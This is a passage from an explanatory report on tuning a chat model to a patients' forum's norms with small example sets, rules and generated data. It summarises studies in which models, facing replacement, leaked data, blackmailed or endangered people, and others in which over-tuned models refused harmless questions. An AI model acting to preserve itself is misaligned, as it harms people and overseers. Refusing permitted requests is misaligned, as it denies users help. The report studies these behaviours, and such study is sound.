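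Here *T* is the task, *δ* is the score to be reached, *θ* is the model's weights and *P* is a program that can use those weights. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights, all of which count towards its length. If a very short program can reach *δ*, most of what the task requires must already be in the model.

The programs were often very short. Before adaptation, the pretrained models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2 percent. To reach their best scores on following precise instructions, the models needed larger programs, of a little over a megabyte.

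A forum would start from a finished chat model, for which the figures were even lower. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, reaching the best score on instruction following took about 3 megabytes after pretraining alone. After the developers' own fine-tuning, anything beyond about 1,250 bytes made little difference, though the developers had included training data for this test, which may explain part of the drop. The forum's 300 examples, at 75,000 tokens, come to roughly 300 kilobytes of plain text, so the amount of information in them is unlikely to be the main limit. SpecAlign's gains from a few hundred generated pairs also support this conclusion.

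Vergara-Browne and colleagues, however, tested mathematics, translation and instruction following rather than norms. A computer can score answers to those tasks, whereas on the forum the score would be the members' judgement. The definition also averages the score over the inputs that actually occur, so even many examples about situations that rarely arise would do little to raise it.

The shortest effective programs were prompts containing a few examples, sometimes with a description of the task. A forum can try this before training a model by putting its 12 rules and a dozen of its best examples in an ordinary chat model's prompt. If members already like the answers, training may add little.

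### Where a small set falls short

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis accept that models learn style quickly but dispute that style is most of what matters. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained several model families on increasing numbers of examples for mathematics, coding, multi-step questions and instruction following. In mathematics and multi-step questions, most of the improvement in format came from the first 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the researchers added more.

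Overall performance *P* grew with the number of examples *D* roughly as a power law, *P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*), where *b* depends on the model and the task. The pattern was less regular for instruction following than for mathematics. To illustrate how slowly such a curve rises, suppose *b* were 5, an invented value. Doubling the examples would then multiply performance by about 1.15. A forum whose model handled 46 percent of difficult cases correctly after 300 examples would reach about 53 percent after 600, and the additional examples would take another 100 hours of members' time.

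Raghavendra and colleagues also found that good style can make poor answers look good. They trained one copy of a model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 percent of the test problems and the mathematics copy 46.5 percent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, it chose the LIMA copy's 84.4 percent of the time and the mathematics copy's less than 1 percent of the time.

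Members of the forum could mistake a change in the model's style for understanding. After 100 examples, the model may say "flares" and "a moan" and ask whether advice is welcome, but still misjudge a phrase such as "stay strong, you'll beat this". Recognising what such a phrase implies seems closer to reasoning than to style, although none of these experiments measured it. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) similarly describes much of what alignment adds as a small set of stylistic tokens, and argues that reasoning may be less superficial than earlier findings suggested.

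Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis doesn't require a few examples to produce top performance. In their version, a little information may be enough for a good score, but a near-perfect score takes far more. The two sides therefore disagree less about the data than about how to describe it. The forum has to decide how often it can tolerate a wrong answer.

Examples are also a poor way to teach a model new facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after a model's pretraining and trained it on a question and answer about each. Even a model that had already practiced multi-step questions then answered only 81 of those same 100 questions correctly, and 55 of 100 that required one further step. When the researchers put the relevant event in the prompt instead, the scores were 86 and 71. Many of the errors came from invented details about the events. If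 a member's example mentions a newly approved drug or the forum's crisis contact, the model may learn to produce such details without getting them right. The forum would do better to supply these facts in the prompt.

**Rare norms.** Suppose only three of the 300 examples show how the forum responds when a member dies. Over three passes, the model trains on them nine times out of 900, nearly always in a batch where the other 15 examples train it towards the forum's usual dry humour. In LIMA, adding 30 conversations to the 1,000 single exchanges raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45.2 to 76.1 percent. Its 13 examples of refusing harmful requests worked less well. The model responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit. When a user wanted to drug a neighbour's barking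 dog, the model suggested a sedative and claimed to have used it on dogs before.

Keeping up a conversation is a broad ability that the model partly had already and uses in every chat, whereas refusing requires it to recognise when a refusal is called for. A rare forum norm is more likely to resemble refusing, so members should write extra examples for it.

Some community norms run against strong habits that a chat model has already learned in training. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites a measurement of how many plausible next steps a model has at each point in a text. The average was about 12 for pretrained models and about 1.2 for models after alignment training. If the developers' training has made cheerful reassurance almost the only likely reply to an ill person, the forum's examples have to bring back a kind of reply that the model now rarely gives.

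Raghavendra and colleagues met this problem when they tried to teach a chat model about news events after its cut-off date. Its developers had trained it to decline questions about such events, and it kept declining. Raising the learning rate to overcome the refusals made its behaviour worse in general. The forum could instead start from a pretrained model, as the PALMS and LIMA researchers did, but then its 300 examples would also have to teach the model to be an assistant. The LIMA researchers did this with 1,000 examples, but still considered their model less robust than commercial products.

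### When more examples of a norm do harm

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on 20,000 general instructions mixed with varying numbers of safe responses to harmful requests, from 100 to 2,000. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe responses and the researchers reviewed them, so the study tests the effect of quantity but not of writing examples by hand.

Researchers read 50 answers to malicious instructions from a model trained without the added safety examples, and 44 were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially, with no clear loss of general ability. But with 2,000, the model responded over-cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless questions that superficially resembled dangerous ones, such as a question about killing weeds.

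The 2,000 examples were only about 9 percent of the mixture. If 200 of the forum's 300 examples correct somebody for overrating a good attitude, they make up two-thirds of the forum's mixture, and the model may start correcting people who have said nothing wrong. Someone who writes "my test came back positive" might get a reply about positive thinking. As with rule-expanded data, the set needs some examples where nobody needs correcting.

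### Overfitting and how to notice it

The weeds case is a form of overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training examples instead of the pattern they were meant to convey. Small sets are prone to it because the model sees few variations and, with many passes, sees each of them often. (Whether a model that avoids it has learned the norm itself is a further question.)

If the forum's model overfits, it might repeat a phrase such as "Flares don't check your mood first" in every other reply. It might mention a brother, or end with a question when somebody has only said thank you. It might also get worse at tasks the examples don't cover, such as summarising a long thread.

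The usual numerical check for overfitting is to keep some examples out of training and measure the probability the model assigns to their responses. If that probability falls while the probability of the training responses keeps rising, the model is probably overfitting. Bianchi and colleagues used this kind of check to decide which saved version of a model to keep.

For open-ended writing, however, the probability a model gives to unseen answers can be a misleading measure of its quality. Zhou and colleagues found that as LIMA's training went on, the model gave less and less probability to 2,000 unseen Stack Exchange answers, yet ChatGPT rated LIMA's own answers more and more highly. This is likely because that probability depends on the exact wording of one answer, when many others would do as well. The researchers planned 15 passes through the training data but chose a version from between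 the fifth and the tenth based on its answers to 50 held-out prompts.

The forum can do the same. If it holds back 40 examples, it still has 260 to train on, which gives about 49 updates over three passes. The engineer can save the model after each pass and have all three versions answer the 40 prompts. One member could read the 120 answers, in random order and without labels, in about two hours.

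## Does the model learn the norm or only the examples?

Either can happen. Fine-tuned models do apply norms to situations unlike any of their examples, but a set of examples usually fits several norms, and the model may learn the wrong one. A written rule can help it learn the right one, especially if the training also covers the reasons for the rule. But a model can state a rule correctly and still break it.

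Most experiments on this question use AI companies' principles or invented tasks. Their findings about how rules and examples interact in training probably apply to a community's data too, but they cannot show whether members would recognise what the model learned as their own norm.

### One set of examples, several norms

A model could learn to side with patients against their families from a whole set of examples, just as it could from the single reply about the sister. Suppose 40 of the forum's examples tell newcomers that a relative is wrong to recommend positive thinking. Those examples fit a norm of siding with patients and the norm the members had in mind, that nobody should imply that attitude affects an illness, equally well.

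The two norms lead to different answers when someone writes, "My sister says I should ring the clinic about this new chest pain. She's always fussing." Any member would tell them to ring the clinic, but a model that has learned the wrong norm might sympathize with them about their sister.

To find out which norm the model learned, the forum needs held-out cases on which the two norms disagree. Checking for overfitting would not reveal this if the held-out examples come from the same writers and describe the same kind of situation as the training examples, because both norms would give the same answers.

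Probability theory gives a simplified picture of the problem. Let *A* be the norm that members intended, *B* the other norm and *D* the examples:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The left side is the odds of *A* against *B* after seeing the examples, and the last fraction is the odds beforehand. The middle fraction compares how well the two norms predict the examples. If both predict all 40 replies equally well, the middle fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change, and another 400 replies of the same kind wouldn't change them either.

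Fine-tuning does not literally calculate these odds, but the formula suggests two remedies. Members can write examples for which the norms require different responses, or the engineer can raise the odds of the intended norm before training the model on any examples.

### The same cheese preferences, two different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to change a model's priors before fine-tuning. They first trained the model on a large collection of synthetic documents discussing a specification, a document that sets out how the model should behave and why. They then fine-tuned it on example conversations.

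A test of this idea used deliberately ambiguous chat transcripts in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things, value American things, or just like cream cheese.

The researchers wrote one specification that explained the cheese preferences by affordability and another that explained them by a fondness for American culture. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese transcripts. The first copy then preferred more affordable items in art, transport and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The transcripts covered none of these subjects. Models trained on the documents but not the transcripts generalised less well.

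The effect is not dependable, however. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. They wanted to know whether the documents and the cheese examples did more together than separately, so for each trait *T*, such as pro-American opinion, they calculated

$$T(\text{documents, cheese}) - T(\text{no documents, cheese}) - T(\text{documents, no cheese}) + T(\text{no documents, no cheese})$$

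A positive result means that the documents changed the trait more in models that also trained on the cheese examples. For Llama, the result was 0.16 for pro-American values but −0.04 for affordability, which was indistinguishable from zero. Of the 12 results across six models and two traits, six were clearly positive, one was barely positive and five were indistinguishable from zero. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and did not have all the original materials, so they may have missed some effects. Still, a forum could not assume that documents about its rules would make its chosen model generalize from the examples as intended.

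Li and colleagues' larger experiment had more consistent results. It used a test in which a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. The specification included an explanation of how fear of termination can undermine good judgement. The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges without tools, so they looked very different from the test.

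| Training | Harmful choices, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful choices, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, but their report isn't the only evidence for the result. Baines and colleagues tested the released models that had received both kinds of training and measured 3 and 11 percent.

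After training on the documents, Qwen2.5-32B also needed one-fortieth as many examples to do about as well. A forum with few volunteers would still need a generator model to write nearly all of the text, because the documents came to 41 million tokens, about 550 times as many as the forum's 300 examples, and the smallest example set had 1,250 conversations. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026), in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, followed up on this work using Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a short bullet-pointed list of traits, which is closer in form to 12 rules. They found that fine-tuning on chats instilled the traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training data.

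Li and colleagues also compared three versions of the specification, all with the same five core rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for each, and one added detailed subrules until it was as long as the version with reasons. Both additions reduced harmful choices and made the models less likely to reinterpret a safety policy to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted the policy this way in 20 percent of cases with the rules alone, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with reasons.

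A forum should therefore be cautious about reducing each rule to one line. The rule about attitude includes a scope and an exception but no reason. Members could add that people who believe attitude affects the illness tend to blame themselves for flares. A model could then apply that reason to "stay strong, you'll beat this", which the rule does not mention.

### Examples that include the reasons

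Examples can also include reasons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In the tests, a model had an opportunity to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 percent of the time on average.

The researchers had Claude generate scenarios that closely resembled the tests, and used a judge model to remove transcripts in which the assistant misbehaved. They then fine-tuned the model on the remaining transcripts, about 10,000 in all. Its rate of misbehavior fell only to 15 percent, even though every example showed the right choice.

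Kutasov and colleagues then generated the responses again with extra instructions in the prompt, for instance to acknowledge uncertainty openly and to oppose deception, and deleted the instructions before training. The assistant made the same choices as before, but its responses discussed the ethics of the situation more often. Training on these responses brought the rate down to about 3 percent. They conclude that the reasons mattered more than the actions. This is plausible, but the instructions also made the responses more deferential and more transparent, so the two datasets differed in other ways.

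Increasing this dataset from about 29 million to 85 million tokens reduced the rate to about 1 percent, but training so close to the test can make a model look better than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training data. A forum could similarly overestimate its model by testing it only on newcomers with tactless relatives.

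The researchers got the same improvement from just 3 million tokens of conversations that hardly resembled the tests. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Claude produced the conversations in six steps, working from its constitution, the long document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave:

1. Divide the constitution into sections that separate prompts can deal with.
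2. Invent scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Draft the user's message.
4. Review and improve the message, for example by cutting background that a real user would leave out.
5. Write a response, with an added instruction encouraging answers in line with the constitution.
6. Review the whole conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

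Leaving out the fourth step raised the rate of misconduct to 2 percent, a difference within the margin of error, but leaving out the sixth raised it to 19 percent, almost as high as before any of this training. Every response came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, yet nearly all the benefit depended on rewriting the response with the constitution in view. A forum that generates data from its rules therefore has good reason to keep the equivalent step.

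Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. With a large collection of both, the rate of blackmail in one set of tests fell from 65 to 19 percent. The documents taught facts about the constitution better than the same content rewritten as questions and answers, but the difference was small when the researchers asked open-ended questions. The benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training favours the high-scoring ones.

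All these results come from a developer's tests on its own models. Kutasov and colleagues say that they tested mainly small and mid-sized models, and that other organisations may find that details of Anthropic's training matter in ways the paper does not document. The subject matter also suits the method, as harm did in Constitutional AI, because Claude can supply reasons against blackmail without help. Only the forum's members can explain why they ask before giving advice.

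Putting reasons in the replies can also make them too long for a forum. In the published sample of Anthropic's advice data, the assistant discusses the user's problem over many paragraphs. A forum member who answered the newcomer that way would seem to be lecturing. The reply about the sister gives its reason in six words, "Flares don't check your mood first", and members could aim for something similar. Longer explanations can go into the rules, where the generator model can use them without copying them into every answer.

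### How a few conflicting examples can undo a norm

Baines and colleagues invented a world to test how firmly a model holds a norm learned from documents. In this world, an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. Under a charter, the clerk first checks which crews qualify, for instance by skill and by the number of voyages that week, and then gives priority to crews that have had less work. The charter has no rule about price. The rival principle is to maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

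The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit principle led to the same choice of crew. In tests where the two principles led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. A copy trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. As in the cheese experiment, the documents determined what the model learned from ambiguous examples.

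Next, the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 percent, with cases in which the clerk chose the cheapest crew over the charter's. Charter-following fell from 90 to 13 percent. In the opposite experiment, 164 charter-following examples cut the profit-trained model's preference for the cheapest crew from 92 to 46 percent.

The other 8,028 examples gave no evidence about which principle was right, so the 164 did not have to outweigh them. In the formula above, each ambiguous example multiplies the odds by 1. If each conflicting example were only twice as likely under the profit principle as under the charter, ten of them would multiply the odds in favour of profit by 1,024.

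Examples that clearly support a norm offer some protection against examples that violate it, but the protection is limited. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the good examples in Li and colleagues' email-agent training with answers that went against the specification. With 2 percent replaced, harmful choices by Qwen2.5-32B rose from 6 to 31 percent, roughly half the 65 percent seen without the documents. Once a fifth of the examples were bad, the model behaved about as badly as before the added training.

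Two percent of the forum's 300 examples is six. Members do not all agree about the norms, and one volunteer who believes that optimism aids recovery could write six examples saying so in an evening. Two percent of the 1,440 replies left from the forum's rule-expanded data is 29, and a lenient judge model could easily let through that many replies saying that a positive outlook "can make a real difference". It isn't clear that six examples would do as much harm as 164, even though the percentage is the same. But members who can check only part of the data should start with replies that mention both attitude and recovery.

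Asking the model about its norms would not reveal the damage. Baines and colleagues trained two models on the charter, one with the conflicting examples and one without. The two showed about the same knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for rules over profit about equally often. In a related experiment, a model that writes out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

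Kutasov and colleagues found a closer connection between what models know and how they act. Their models' recall of the constitution was highly correlated with their behaviour in the blackmail tests, but the models still gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The forum should therefore judge its model by its replies to ill people and give little weight to how well it can explain the 12 rules.

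### Rules that no example demonstrates

A forum that writes only 300 examples may have none for some of its rules. Baines and colleagues tested how well models follow such rules by leaving two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples, while training documents about the charter covered all seven. GLM-4.5-Air followed the two missing clauses 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a version trained without the documents. In a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the documents raised the figure only from 26 to 37 percent. Both models fully learned the five clauses that had examples, with or without the documents.

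Even the gain on the missing clauses came partly from examples, because many of the documents included worked cases. When the researchers replaced those cases with general descriptions of clerks following the two clauses, the gain shrank in both models.

Fine-tuning can also weaken rules that its examples leave out. The researchers invented a programming language, Python 4, and trained models on documents about it. They then fine-tuned the models on code that demonstrated four of the language's rules but not four others. Most of the fine-tuning examples were Python 4 solutions, and about a tenth were ordinary chat. The table shows how often the models used each group of rules in problems that called for them.

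| Model | Rules | No examples | 256 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | Demonstrated | 16% | 81% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Not demonstrated | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Demonstrated | 39% | 91% | 88% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Not demonstrated | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Demonstrated | 76% | 90% | 91% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Not demonstrated | 75% | 68% | 50% |

The models generally followed the undemonstrated rules less often as the number of examples grew, and the smallest model declined most. This is possibly because the examples taught them that Python 4 differs from ordinary Python only in the four demonstrated ways. Similarly, if the forum's 300 examples never show how members handle advertising, the model may learn that an advertisement needs no special response, even if it trained on documents containing the rule.

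These tasks have only one right answer and the models had not been trained on the rules before, whereas a chat model has already learned something about how to respond to advertising or grief. Baines and colleagues also trained most versions only once, and they expect that AI companies have better methods. The effects may therefore be larger or smaller on a forum.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, gives a further reason for caution about documents. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, on about 340 million tokens of stories, articles and other texts in which AIs behave well. They trained a second copy on texts in which AIs behave badly, and gave a third neither set of texts. All three then received the same training in reasoning. On multiple-choice questions resembling the texts,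 the copy trained on good behaviour did best and the copy trained on bad behaviour did worst, as expected. On most tests of chat behaviour, those two copies scored about the same, and when the models worked as agents, the researchers found no reliable difference among the three. In one chat test, the copy trained on bad behaviour did better than the copy trained on good behaviour.

OpenAI's result suggests that describing good conduct in many stories is a weak substitute for demonstrating it in the kind of conversation the model will be used for. It doesn't directly contradict Li and colleagues, because OpenAI did not test documents that explain a specification and its reasons, and left out the safety training that would normally follow.

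### Experiments nearer to a group's values

Two studies come closer to a community's situation because they concern values that some groups hold and others don't. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) wanted a language model to show more concern for animals. A generator model wrote about 2,500 documents, such as institutional reports, in which AI systems and organisations treat animal welfare as part of good decision-making. The researchers trained some copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on these documents and others on a similar number of question-and-answer pairs in which an assistant responds compassionately. A judge model then scored the copies on 26 new questions.

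The copy trained on documents scored 76.8 percent and the copy trained on answers scored 40.4 percent. However, the first copy learned from 5.12 million tokens and the second from only 0.19 million, so the comparison cannot show that documents work better than the same number of tokens of answers. A separate experiment compared documents about animals with documents about urban density. The model trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion for humans, whom the training data never mentioned, so it had learned something broader than a set of statements about animals.

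The model did not retain what it had learned. After the researchers fine-tuned both copies on 2,500 unrelated instructions, the copies scored 47.9 and 41.7 percent. After 5,000, they scored 52.2 and 51.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. A forum that trains a model on its norms and later fine-tunes it for another task, such as summarising threads, should test the model on the norms again afterwards.

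The score also varied with the model that wrote the training documents. With identical templates, it was 46.7 percent for documents written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 38.4 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3 percent for Grok-4-Fast. Each figure comes from a single training run, and nobody has checked the judge model's scores against human ratings. But if the differences are real, a forum could use the same rules and get a different model depending on which company's model expanded them into documents.

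Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025), in *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, studied actual communities of Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers and of conservative and liberal Twitter users in the United States. They asked whether a model fine-tuned on a community's posts learns how members respond to uncertain news or only remembers what they said. They fine-tuned models on posts written before certain events, suppressed the parts of each model most closely associated with those events, and then gave it anonymised reports of the events, such as alleged crimes by Russian troops in an unnamed Ukrainian town.

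Classifiers trained on experts' labels sorted the responses by stance, such as disputing a report or demanding evidence. The mix of stances stayed close to that of the real community even when the model could no longer recall the event. The models were also consistent. For each report, the researchers generated five responses and calculated the entropy of their stances:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

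Here *p*ₖ is the share of the five responses that take stance *k*. The entropy is 0 if all five agree and about 0.72 bits if they split four to one. Models adapted to a community stayed below 0.7 bits on average, while the control models exceeded 1.2.

This is the best evidence here that a model can learn a community's way of responding and apply it to something new. But the training data were large collections of existing posts, not a few hundred examples written for training. Simply instructing a model to answer as, say, a Russian war blogger also reproduced the pattern, which suggests that pretraining had already covered these communities. It is unlikely to have covered a patients' forum as thoroughly. The classifiers also recognised broad stances, and a reply can express the right stance in a way that no member would.

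### What rules add to examples, and examples to rules

When a forum relies on examples written by its members, rules mainly help to narrow down what the examples could mean. No practical number of replies to newcomers would establish the scope, exception and reason that the rule about attitude can state in a few sentences. Members could also note beside each example which rule it applies and why. An engineer could use these notes to generate documents, or just to find rules without examples.

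For a forum that relies on rule-expanded data, human examples help clarify what a rule's words mean. *Masked IRL (2025)*, a study of robots that learn from instructions and demonstrations, uses the instruction "Stay away," which doesn't specify what to avoid. A language model receives the instruction, a person's demonstration and the shortest path the robot could have taken. If the demonstrated path keeps clear of a table and the shortest one doesn't, the language model can infer that the instruction means "Stay away from the table."

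The forum could clarify "imply" in the same way. For a message containing "stay strong, you'll beat this", the engineer would give a language model the rule, a member's reply and an ordinary chatbot's reply, and ask it to write a more precise rule that explains the difference. Members would have to approve the new wording, because two replies can differ for reasons unrelated to the rule, such as the member being tired.

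Whichever strategy the forum chooses, it should include pairs of messages that look alike but call for different replies. Under the forum's norm, "my gratitude list keeps me sane" needs no correction, while "my gratitude list keeps the flares away" does. A model that had only learned to correct everyone who mentions gratitude, or to agree with everyone who is ill, would treat the two messages alike. Members could write 20 such pairs, put ten in the training data and keep ten for testing. If the model corrects both people in a held-out pair, or neither, it has not learned the norm.

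## What is lost when a model writes on a community's behalf?

When a generator model writes the examples, a rule's meaning can shift several times before it reaches the trained model. Unwritten norms don't reach the trained model at all unless they happen to match what the generator produces. Little of either loss shows up in the pipeline's own scores.

Each available study tests one part of this process, mostly with survey answers or general question answering. The studies are more useful for predicting what kinds of errors a forum would see than for predicting how often those errors would occur.

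### Four points where one rule can change its meaning

Suppose the forum wrote its rule about attitude in response to a bad month in which relatives and a few other members told people they weren't trying hard enough to get well. Those people were bothered specifically by the blame.

The first shift comes with the wording. The rule forbids a claim about positive attitudes and doesn't mention blame, so "You'd have more energy if you made yourself get up" complies with it. (Some of the public's statements changed in a similar way when researchers edited them for Collective Constitutional AI.)

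The generator has only this wording to work from. Its 40 situations might all feature somebody who praises positive thinking and leave out a husband who thinks his wife is lazy. One of its replies might be, "Be gentle with yourself, because stress is the last thing your body needs right now." This reply sounds kind but implies that staying calm holds off a flare.

The judge model will pass this reply if it treats the rule as a ban on praising positivity. It might also reject a joke that members would enjoy, such as "I'm a miserable sod and my bloods are perfect", because the joke links mood to test results.

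The last shift happens in training, where too many similar examples can make the model over-correct. If most of the 120 or so replies for this rule include a line like "Her outlook won't change what the lupus does", the model could respond with a correction about optimism when someone asks whether to tell their doctor about feeling depressed. The members wanted less blame, but their model would lecture people about positivity and still let blame through.

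### Errors in condensing what members wrote

The wording can go wrong even earlier if a forum has a model draft its rules from old threads or a members' survey. *GPT is Not an Annotator* (Felkner, Thompson and May, 2024) tests a model on a similar task. Human annotators had read survey answers in which LGBTQ+ and Jewish people described stereotypes they had encountered, and had reduced each answer to short statements that could complete a sentence such as "All lesbians...". The work is slow, and reading accounts of abuse for hours is distressing, so the researchers tried GPT-3.5-Turbo instead. They made its task easier by prompting it for the same number of statements that the annotators had found in each answer.

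For the LGBTQ+ survey, 38 percent of the model's statements were correct and another 22 percent needed only grammatical changes. But 31 percent described something that was not in the answer, and 6 percent stated the opposite of it. For the Jewish survey, the model invented nearly 20 percent of its statements and reversed the answer's meaning in about 3 percent. Others were cut too short to mean anything, such as "Jews believe".

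The model's inventions were repetitive. For LGBTQ+ respondents, it often produced "are confused" and "struggle with mental health." Both are real stereotypes, but the survey was meant to record what these particular people had experienced.

The model reversed statements about lesbians most often, in 29 percent of cases, though the published percentages fit a count of only five out of 17. Many lesbians had reported being catcalled, and the model produced "Lesbians catcall others". An automatic similarity check is unlikely to catch such an error, because the wrong statement shares most of its words with the right one.

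Felkner and colleagues then built two bias tests from each survey, one using the human statements and one using GPT's, and scored the same language models on both. A model's score is the share of sentence pairs in which it gives a stereotype a higher probability for the targeted group than for a comparison group. If GPT's statements were a fair substitute, the two versions would give similar results. The *R*² between the two sets of scores, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none, was 0.73 for the Jewish survey, 0.14 for the LGBTQ+ survey and 0 for the part about lesbians. A developer who used GPT's version of the LGBTQ+ test would learn very little about how a model scores on the community's version.

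GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer of these errors. But GPT-3.5 had members' own words in its prompt, while a generator that expands 12 rules has to invent what members would say.

### Invented members who sound alike

The forum's pipeline generates messages in the voices of newcomers, carers and jokers. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested how well models represent groups of people. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities. Participants answered open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society, either as themselves or while imitating a member of a group they did not belong to. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, then answered as members of each group.

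For several groups, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to what members wrote. For people with impaired vision, this was true in 18 of 24 comparisons on the question about life in American society (six measures of similarity for each of four models). One model's answer about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, began with regret at being unable to "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border".

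Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text, which rarely states who wrote it. When a text does name a group, the writer may well be an outsider. Text about illness probably has the same problem, since doctors, charities and relatives write much of what mentions lupus.

The models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. Across 100 answers, GPT-4 tended to use only three of five possible positions. When the researchers raised the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, GPT-4 produced gibberish before its answers varied as much as people's. The effects were weak on narrower tasks, such as deciding whether a message is toxic, so invented messages and replies are more at risk than simple labels.

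Tests from 2026 complicate the picture. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated survey answers with real ones. Political views explained about 10 percent of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent in the models. The paper presents this as the opposite of flattening, because the models exaggerated how far group membership decides opinion. The two findings may nevertheless describe the same fault. The share of variation that groups explain is

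$$\frac{B}{B + W}$$

where *B* is the variation between groups and *W* is the variation within them. If *B* is 1 and *W* is 9, groups explain 10 percent. A model that reproduced *B* exactly but reduced *W* to 0.6 would raise the figure to about 63 percent, simply by making everyone in a group answer alike. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study that supports this reading, in which simulated people varied less than real ones on 154 of 164 outcomes.

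According to *Population Fidelity* (2026), models approximate the centre of survey answers but rarely reproduce which groups resemble one another. Whether they seem to shrink or exaggerate the differences between groups depends partly on how researchers collect the answers. If the same holds for a forum, the generator may get the average patient about right but write a joker who jokes in every line and a newcomer who is only ever frightened. A real member who usually jokes can be terrified in the week of a scan.

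### Why a judge model can miss the generator's errors

Models from the same family learn from much of the same text, so a generator and a judge may interpret "imply" in the same way. If that isn't the members' way, the judge will approve the generator's mistakes. The forum needs to know how many of the replies that pass are wrong by members' standards:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{P(\text{passed} \mid \text{wrong}) \times P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{passed})}$$

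The pipeline measures only the denominator. Suppose that 480 of the 2,400 drafts are wrong and that the judge passes every good one.

| Judge model | Wrong drafts it rejects | Replies that pass | Wrong replies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interprets the rule much as members do | 80% | 2,016 (84%) | 96 (5%) |
| Shares the generator's interpretation | 10% | 2,352 (98%) | 432 (18%) |

The worse dataset has the better pass rate.

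The closest experimental evidence concerns taste rather than interpretation. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) had two Llama 3.1 models compare summaries of 100 news articles. People wrote some of the summaries and various models wrote the rest. On a scale where 0 means no preference, the smaller Llama model favoured its own summaries over those from other sources by 0.26, and model-written summaries over human ones by 0.56. For the larger one, the figures were 0.24 and 0.62.

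The generated summaries may have been better, which would justify some of this preference. Fine-tuning on human-written answers removed both biases from the smaller judge, but that judge then chose each source's summaries about half the time, so it may have stopped distinguishing good summaries from bad ones. The larger judge still favoured model-written text by 0.50. A forum's judge model could similarly favour smooth, generated replies and score "did you just need a moan?" below them.

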